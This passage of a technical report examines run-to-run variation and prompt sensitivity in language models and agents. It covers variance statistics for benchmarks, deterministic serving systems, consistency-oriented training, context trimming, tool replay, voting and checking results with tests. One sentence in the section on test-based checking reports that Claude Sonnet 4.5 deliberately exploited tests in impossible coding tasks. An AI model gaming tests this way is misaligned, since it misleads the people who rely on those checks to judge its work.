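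Part of the drop is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent questions all right only 89% of the time, even if the related prompts don't confuse it. The family score also requires success across both repeated attempts and related questions, so it reflects both randomness and sensitivity to the question.

Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and they wanted failures that people would find shocking. The questions are therefore also not a fair sample of easy questions. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text.

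GPT-6.2 Astra was consistently right on 92.4% of these families, but it passed all three attempts on only 46.7% of ShellBench tasks. We can't tell from these figures how much inconsistency comes from acting in many steps, because the agent tasks are also harder and graded more strictly.

### Separating the effect of a change from chance

To measure the effect of wording, researchers need to run the unchanged prompt many times and each variant many times. They can then compare the spread between the variants with the spread within each one. Suppose we test four versions of the refund agent's instructions on the same 100 cases, with five rounds for each version:

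| Instructions | Cases handled correctly in each round | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71, 75, 73, 69, 72 | 72 | 5 |
| Polite | 73, 69, 72, 75, 71 | 72 | 5 |
| Terse | 63, 67, 61, 64, 65 | 64 | 5 |
| Detailed | 72, 71, 75, 69, 73 | 72 | 5 |

If we ran only one round of each version, we might get 69 with the polite instructions and 67 with the terse ones and see almost no effect, or we might get 75 and 61 and see a very large one.

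The five rounds give a better answer. The variance within each version is 5, so by chance alone the average of five rounds would have a variance of $5/5 = 1$. The variance of the four averages is

$$\frac{2^2 + 2^2 + (-6)^2 + 2^2}{3} = 16$$

Subtracting the chance part leaves a variance of 15 for the wording, or a standard deviation of 3.9 points. The intraclass correlation, with versions instead of tasks as the groups, is $15/(15+5) = 0.75$, so three quarters of the variance between rounds comes from the instructions. Judging by the averages, only the terse version differs from the rest. The insider-trading study used part of this method when it ran six batches of its original text.

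ShellBench allows the same comparison between scaffolds. GPT-6 Astra's average scores in the five scaffolds were 65.3%, 64.7%, 64.7%, 62.4% and 55.4%, a variance of 17. Chance differences between repeated rounds would produce a variance of only about 0.9. Most of the gap comes from the lowest score, which was in Claude Code. Without it, the variance falls to 1.6, which is not clearly more than chance would produce.

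Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, extend the idea to series of actions. For each task, they calculate the average similarity $S$ between pairs of runs with the original prompt, between pairs with a changed prompt, and between pairs with one of each:

$$D = S_{\text{original}} + S_{\text{changed}} - 2S_{\text{across}}$$

Suppose the average similarity is 0.80 between two runs with the original prompt, 0.78 between two runs with the changed prompt, and 0.70 between one run with each. Then $D = 0.80 + 0.78 - 2 \times 0.70 = 0.18$. If the change had no effect, the three similarities would be equal apart from chance, and $D$ would average zero. An agent's runs can therefore vary a lot by chance without making the agent appear sensitive to the change.

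The formula needs at least two runs of the original prompt for each task, but the paper's description of the experiments lists only one. A separate test in the same paper checks whether outputs are perfectly consistent. Ordinary randomness is enough to cause a failure on that test, so a failure does not show that the perturbation had an effect.

### How many runs does a comparison need?

Suppose two agents each complete a benchmark $n$ times, and each agent's score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs. The average of $n$ independent scores has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. The difference between two such averages has twice that variance, so its standard error is $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$.

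By the usual 5% standard, a difference counts as statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true difference $\delta$ must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it:

$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

If $\sigma$ is 1.5 points, detecting a difference of 2 points takes $15.68 \times 2.25 / 4 = 8.8$, or about 9 rounds for each agent. Halving the difference quadruples the number of rounds:

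| True difference | Rounds for each agent, σ = 1.5 | Rounds for each agent, σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 3 | 9 |
| 2 points | 9 | 36 |
| 1 point | 36 | 142 |

The smallest numbers are slightly too low, because researchers must also estimate $\sigma$ from the same few rounds.

A larger benchmark has a smaller $\sigma$, because chance successes and failures average out over more tasks. For GPT-6 Astra on ShellBench, the score from one attempt at each of the 100 tasks has a standard deviation of about 3 points. With one attempt per task at each of the three effort levels, it is about 1.7 points. In the 60,000-run coding study, which had 500 tasks per round, it was close to 1 point.

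On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-6.1 Sol by 1.1 points. Each model completed 15 rounds of 300 attempts, with three rounds in each scaffold, but by the formula, detecting a difference that small takes about 40 rounds. The ranking could therefore easily be due to chance.

Repeating the benchmark also cannot correct for the choice of tasks. Even if one model leads after a thousand rounds, the other might lead on a different set of 100 everyday tasks.

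### Changes that an average hides

A model's total score can stay about the same even when many of its results on individual tasks change. Two attempts by GPT-6 Astra at the same ShellBench task, with the same settings, ended differently about 17.5% of the time. At that rate, about 53 results change between one round of 300 attempts and the next. Most of these changes cancel out, so the two totals typically differ by only about 7.

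A new prompt can have real effects on individual cases that cancel out in the average. Suppose rewording the refund agent's instructions lowers its chance of success from 90% to 60% on half the cases and raises it from 60% to 90% on the other half. The average is 75% both times, so the Princeton measure of prompt robustness would be a perfect 1, even though the chance of success changed by 30 percentage points on every case.

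Comparing results case by case reveals the change. If the chance of success on a case is $p_1$ with the first prompt and $p_2$ with the second, then

- two attempts with the first prompt disagree with probability $2p_1(1-p_1)$,
- two attempts with the second prompt disagree with probability $2p_2(1-p_2)$, and
- one attempt with each disagrees with probability $p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)$.

Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves exactly $(p_1 - p_2)^2$. In the example, two attempts with the same prompt disagree 33% of the time on average, which is the noise floor, and attempts with different prompts disagree 42% of the time. The difference is 9 percentage points, or 0.09, and its square root is 0.3, the 30-point change on each case.

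### When variety in method is harmless

The Princeton consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and resources such as time and cost. An agent can therefore lose points for solving a task in different ways. The most accurate agent on the leaderboard, at 80.0%, has an outcome consistency of 0.85, while another agent with 66.5% accuracy has 0.69. Both score 0.77 for overall consistency because the less accurate agent's actions and resource use vary less from run to run.

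For many users, this penalizes the better agent. GPT-6 Astra took anywhere from two to seven steps to clean up the same spreadsheet, and every result was correct. A finance team that needs to predict costs might care about the number of steps, but that is a separate question from whether the work is correct.

However, the order of actions can matter. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that sometimes charges a customer's card before checking the stock. If the software stops between the two steps, the customer has paid for something that may not be available. Varying the order also makes the agent harder to audit for compliance.

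Raj and colleagues suggest giving more weight to differences near the end of a run, since an agent needs some freedom to explore at the start. This weighting could hide important early mistakes. In the coding runs that Shen and colleagues resampled, the largest drop in the chance of success typically came a little over a quarter of the way through.

A fairer measure would depend on what the task requires. For the refund agent, it would ignore the order of two harmless lookups but count every run that issued a refund before checking whether the company had already issued one.

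## What reduces the sensitivity, and at what cost?

Engineers can remove almost all the variation that comes from rounding, and the resulting slowdown shrank sharply during 2026. Sensitivity to wording is harder to reduce. Training has lowered it for single questions, but the two training studies below did not test agents. In long runs, developers can shorten or restart the context, or they can accept that runs will differ and try to catch the bad results.

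### Checking tokens for rounding differences

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in a batch, including those that don't need repeatable answers. *LLM-42* describes a system from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington that lets users ask for repeatability one request at a time. Its method, decode-verify-rollback, has four steps:

1. The server writes a few dozen tokens in the ordinary way, batching the request with other users' requests.
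2. The same model processes those tokens again in a block of fixed size. Because the block always has the same shape, the kernels add the numbers in the same order every time.
3. The server keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement, takes the next token from the check and discards the rest.
4. It replaces the stored keys and values with those from the check, so that old rounding errors cannot affect later tokens.

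Suppose the first pass generates "the order was refunded yesterday", but the check produces "delivered" instead of "refunded". The server keeps "the order was delivered", discards "yesterday" and continues from there. The user sees only text that has passed the check.

Checking is fairly efficient because the model can process a whole block at once, and more than half of the requests needed no rollback. Small blocks use the GPU poorly, but with large blocks, a single changed token means more work has to be redone. Recomputation added 6.8% to the work with blocks of 32 tokens and 46.4% with blocks of 256. The system therefore checks small blocks from several requests together.

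In a test where one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, LLM-42 reduced tokens generated per second by 2%, compared with 56% for batch-invariant kernels.

Newer software has removed much of this advantage. *Detent* keeps the fast kernels and fixes only the settings that would otherwise depend on the batch. This makes every request repeatable and takes 4% to 17% longer per token than standard software. In its comparison on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, LLM-42's median response time was 15% to 20% longer than Detent's when only 2% of requests needed repeatable answers, and about four to five times as long when all of them did. LLM-42 was slightly faster only when processing long documents offline with at most a fifth of the requests needing repeatability.

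Detent has to fix its settings in advance, so its speed depends on predicting the traffic. In the worst case, with settings chosen for one kind of traffic, Detent took 4.17 times as long on another.

*MarginGate* (2026) instead reduces the checking by checking a token only when the margin is small, since rounding is unlikely to change the choice when the margin is large. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, it checked 18.6% of steps in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The method would miss a flip at a margin above the threshold, so the threshold has to be high enough.

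### Training the model to have wider margins

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* tests whether training can make near-ties less common, which would add no cost when the model runs. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss $L_{CE}$:

$$L = L_{CE} + \lambda \max(0,\ m - g)$$

Here $g$ is the margin between the model's top two tokens, $m$ is the target margin and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. With $m = 1.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, a margin of 0.5 adds a penalty of 1, and a margin of 2 adds none. The researchers set the target to twice a high estimate of the rounding error, which they measured beforehand.

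They trained a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, with and without the penalty:

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the margin penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Answers whose text changed with batch size | 53.8% | 38.1% |
| Flipped tokens | 197 | 128 |
| Median margin at a flip | 0.125 logits | 0.125 logits |
| Correct answers | 35.9% | 33.1% |

The penalty made flips about a third less common, but some could still happen because the hardware made errors of the same size and some near-ties remained. The model also became slightly less accurate. The penalty rewards it for favoring its top token more strongly, even when that token is wrong.

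The benefit did not carry over to programming problems, where the mathematics-trained models' answers diverged slightly more often with the penalty than without it.

Wider margins could in principle also stop small effects of rewording from changing the output, but the study did not test this. Rewording often has much larger effects than rounding errors do. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, Liu and Chu found that a token's log probability changed by an average of 2.49 between prompts with the same meaning, so a target margin of 1.5 logits would probably prevent only some of the changes in output.

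### What a repeatable server leaves unchanged

*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) formally defines determinism for a fixed model and configuration. Two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state for random sampling must receive exactly the same logits at every position both reach.

Determinism does not make a model less sensitive to small changes in its prompt. A deterministic model gives the same output for the same prompt, but a prompt with one extra space is a different prompt, so its output may differ by any amount. Determinism does make the sensitivity easier to measure, because any change in the output must come from the edit.

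Detent also doesn't make the answers more accurate. In *Detent*'s tests, Qwen3-30B-A3B running on standard software changed its answers to 33 of 1,319 mathematics problems when the load on the server changed. Its accuracy ranged from 93.7% to 94.0% with standard software and from 93.5% to 94.2% with Detent.

A setting meant to make outputs repeatable may not do so in every case. Qin and colleagues tested the batch-invariant mode of vLLM on Llama-3.1-8B, and the logits matched in all 784 comparisons. On the smaller Gemma 3 4B, with the same attention software, they matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons between batches, and in none of the 90 comparisons where the server had split the prompt into pieces of different sizes. The logits from the team's own system matched in every test, and a computer-checked proof covers its scheduling and caching. However, it was slower than the deterministic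 modes of SGLang, another serving program.

### Training on many phrasings and formats

To make a model less sensitive to wording, developers can train it on several phrasings of each question. Training changes each weight in the direction that would improve the answer, but Sadrieh found that this direction often differs between phrasings. For 57% of the weights in a small Llama model, at least two phrasings produced changes in opposite directions. Averaging the changes, as ordinary training does, made the update about a fifth smaller.

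Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, first drops the smallest changes. For each weight, it then picks the direction with the larger total and averages only the changes in that direction. If three phrasings produce changes of 3, 2 and −1 to a weight, ordinary averaging gives 1.33 and Prompt-TIES gives 2.5.

The main measure was the variance in each question's score across phrasings, which ranges from 0, when every phrasing scores the same, to 0.25. Prompt-TIES and a close variant roughly halved the variance, to about 0.06, in two models with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters. This reduced the Llama model's accuracy somewhat, but not the Qwen model's.

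The advantage disappeared in two models with 8 billion parameters. Sadrieh attributes this to LoRA, a training method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. Both larger models used LoRA and neither smaller one did, so size could also be responsible.

A model that answers consistently can still be wrong. Sadrieh examined six questions on which the small Llama model was especially sensitive to phrasing after ordinary training. After Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer to four of them under every phrasing, but at least one of those answers was wrong.

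Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, varied the form of the answer. They turned each of 11,842 multiple-choice questions into true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended versions, with three paraphrases of each. A model solved a format if it got at least two of the three right. These are the results for GLM4-9B:

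| Training | Amount of training data | Solved in at least one format | Solved in all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 76.7% | 12.1% |
| Multiple choice only | 1.9 | 81.6% | 12.1% |
| All formats for 30% of questions, chosen at random | 1.9 | 90.4% | 17.0% |
| All formats for every question | 4.0 | 92.2% | 19.6% |

The amount of data is measured relative to the original multiple-choice set. Training on more multiple-choice questions had no effect on consistency, while training on the same amount of data in several formats improved it.

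Part of the improvement comes from the hardest format, filling in blanks, where accuracy rose from 24.8% to 32.5%. But among the questions the model solved in that format, the share it solved in all four formats also rose, from 49% to 60%. The third column is less informative, since a model that guessed at random would get true-or-false questions right half the time.

A larger model, GLM4-32B, solved 26.0% of questions in all four formats before this training and 31.1% after it. Even before the training, it was more consistent than the smaller model was afterward.

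Sadrieh tested the models on tasks such as commonsense reasoning and working out what a pronoun refers to, and Liu and colleagues used exam and reasoning questions. Neither evaluation required the models to choose tools or respond to the tools' output over many steps. A steadier first answer might help an agent, but we can't tell from these results whether its later actions would also be steadier.

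### When a small difference should matter

Training for consistency can teach a model to ignore changes that ought to affect its answer. Some methods directly penalize a model for responding differently to two versions of a request. If someone wrongly pairs "refund order A173" with "refund order A178", the penalty trains the model to ignore the order number. In the sentence that Sofroniew and colleagues used, a few digits were likewise the difference between a safe dose of Tylenol and a dangerous one.

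Careful screening reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. In Liu and colleagues' data, two language models reviewed each rewrite, and a third settled disagreements. When people checked a sample of the accepted rewrites, they judged the meaning to be unchanged in 97.8% of their judgments, but the correct answer to be unchanged in only 91.7%.

Another safeguard is to add training on contrasting pairs. Sadrieh tested an existing method, CoIN, that moves a model's hidden states closer together for two phrasings of the same question and farther apart for different questions phrased the same way. CoIN's results were fairly consistent across models, but in every case at least one simpler way of choosing and arranging the phrasings, without CoIN's extra objective, did as well or better.

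Winograd schemas, which are among Sadrieh's test questions, can test directly for the problem. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the word "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", it refers to the suitcase. A model that has learned to ignore small edits would give the same answer for both sentences. An equivalent test for a refund agent would include pairs of requests that differ only in the order number, the amount or the word "not".

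### Trimming, summarizing and restarting

Developers have three main ways to remove accumulated material from an agent's context, and each can also remove something the agent needs:

| Remedy | What the agent keeps | What it can lose | Possible result in the refund case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimming | Recent messages, and sometimes the original instructions | Old facts and the reasons for earlier decisions | It forgets that the customer already supplied a receipt |
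| Summarizing | A shorter account of the whole run | Exact wording, numbers and conditions | "Refund within 30 days if unopened" becomes "refund within 30 days" |
| Restarting | The task and anything saved outside the context | Everything else, including which approaches failed | It repeats a failed lookup, or pays a refund that it has already paid |

In Kaplanski's experiments, inserted text had a less lasting effect when the software trimmed the context to keep only recent text. But if the software deletes text near the start of the context, the server has to recompute its results for the text that follows instead of reusing stored ones.

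Summaries can drop rules that the agent has to follow. A safer design keeps rules, order numbers and completed payments in a separate record, which the software copies exactly into each new context.

Restarting removes the agent's own mistakes from its context, so it should prevent the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues observed. It works best at points where software can check the work so far. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of making a fatal mistake at each of 50 steps. It will avoid fatal mistakes in 36% of runs. Now suppose software checks the work after each ten-step stage and, if it finds a mistake, restores the last good state and lets the agent retry the stage once. Each stage then succeeds 96.7% of the time, and all five succeed in 84% of runs. A run takes at most about 59 steps on average. This calculation assumes that the check is perfect and that the software can undo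 the agent's actions.

Activation capping can limit drift away from the assistant character without deleting any text, but its tests did not include agents with tools.

### Recording and replaying tool results

Tools also add variation, because a search index or database can change between runs. The software can remove this variation by recording every tool call and its result, then returning the recorded result whenever the agent makes the same call in a later run.

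Replay lets engineers test a new prompt against the same order history without contacting real customers or paying refunds. It can also return an agent to the middle of a failed run. Shen and colleagues used a form of replay, repeating an agent's recorded commands in a fresh copy of the software.

Recorded tool results are useful only while the agent stays close to the original run. If the agent has a 90% chance of making the recorded call at each step, only about 35% of runs will still match after ten steps. When a run no longer matches, the software has to query the live tool, simulate a result or stop. A live result reintroduces outside variation, and a simulated one may be wrong.

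Replay also leaves the model's own variation in place, as Yagubyan's experiment with repeatable tools showed.

### Voting over several runs

If runs differ by chance, the software can run the agent several times and take the most common result. With three independent runs that each succeed with probability $p$, the chance that at least two succeed is

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

Whether this helps depends on how the errors are distributed. The table assumes that all wrong runs give the same wrong answer:

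| Pattern of success | One run | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% chance on every task | 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 40% chance on every task | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |
| Always right on the same 70% of tasks | 70% | 70% | 70% |

In the last row, the runs share errors, which can happen when every run uses the same model, reads the same outdated policy or misunderstands an ambiguous request in the same way. All five refund agents may then agree on the wrong decision, which would make that decision look more trustworthy. Varying the model or the documents may make errors less alike, but different models can also make the same mistakes.

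The ShellBench results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that voting might add little on realistic tasks. Single attempts passed 62.5% of the time, and the published success rates imply that at least two of three attempts passed in about 63.6% of cases. A majority vote would therefore have raised the success rate by about one percentage point at three times the cost, while always choosing a passing attempt when there was one would have raised it by nearly 13 points. Many of these tasks also produce documents, which software cannot simply count as votes.

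### Checking results with tests

A test can accept a correct result even when most runs are wrong. If an agent has a 60% chance of repairing a program, three independent attempts have a 93.6% chance of producing at least one correct repair, which a reliable test would find.

Real tests miss some errors. Suppose that the agent keeps trying until a result passes, and that the test accepts a bad result with probability $f$. The chance that the accepted result is good is

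$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

With $f = 10\%$, this is 94% for a task the agent gets right 60% of the time, but only 53% for one it gets right 10% of the time. On hard tasks, repeated attempts give the agent more chances to produce an error the test can't detect. The agent may also deliberately exploit the test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in some of the impossible coding tasks.

Actions that are hard to undo have to be checked beforehand. Before the refund agent pays, ordinary software can confirm that the order belongs to the customer, that the amount is correct and that the company has not already refunded it. These checks catch several expensive mistakes, whatever led the agent to make them, but they can't establish whether a complaint is honest.

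### Should a model's output vary?

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue against making determinism the default. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible texts, and a fixed output shows only one of them. If a model gives a dangerous answer in 1% of random samples, its most likely answer may still be safe. Repeating a deterministic test a thousand times would then not reveal the danger, whereas 300 random samples would have about a 95% chance of including at least one dangerous answer.

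Variation can also help a model solve problems, because a second attempt may succeed where the first failed. Joshi and colleagues tested older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, on original and reworded questions, comparing one answer at temperature zero with a majority vote over ten answers at temperature 0.7. GPT-4o's accuracy on the reworded questions was 75% to 84% of its accuracy on the originals with one answer, and 87% to 93% with the vote. On sentiment classification, however, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B did slightly better with one answer.

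The second method uses random sampling as well as ten times as many answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from voting. Testing a single sampled answer would have separated the two effects. The paper's figures are also inconsistent, since it reports a range of 0.89 to 0.96 for Llama 3 8B across four tasks but lists 0.80 and 0.86 for two of them.

The argument applies mainly to using one answer at temperature zero, which is only one way to make a system deterministic. A server can sample at temperature 1 and still be repeatable if it fixes both the seed and the order of addition. In *Detent*, all 512 sampled answers from each of three models were bit-for-bit identical when the server repeated them in different batches. This reduced throughput by 8% to 16%.

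Joshi and colleagues accept that some work needs exact repeatability:

- **Debugging:** If an agent pays the wrong customer once in 500 runs, engineers need to reproduce that run before they can test a fix. They also need the tool results from the time, since the seed does not control the database.
- **Audit:** Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, argues that nobody can audit a trillion-parameter model by reading it, so an auditor has to check that the stated inputs produce the stated outputs. Hatta's main concern is whether others can rebuild a model from its training data and code, but the same reasoning applies to an agent's decision. A repeated decision proves what the system did, not that the decision was right.
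- **Training:** In reinforcement learning, one program generates a model's practice answers and another recalculates their probabilities. If the two round differently, training can become unstable. In one comparison in *Detent*, a small model's reward fell from 0.73 to 0.44 with standard software, while with matching calculations it rose to 0.84.

A scientific comparison needs runs that are both repeatable and varied. If researchers run two agents once each on a deterministic server, anyone with the same setup can reproduce the scores, but the difference between the scores may still depend on the seed. Running each agent with 20 recorded seeds would show how much its results vary, and other researchers could still repeat any run exactly.
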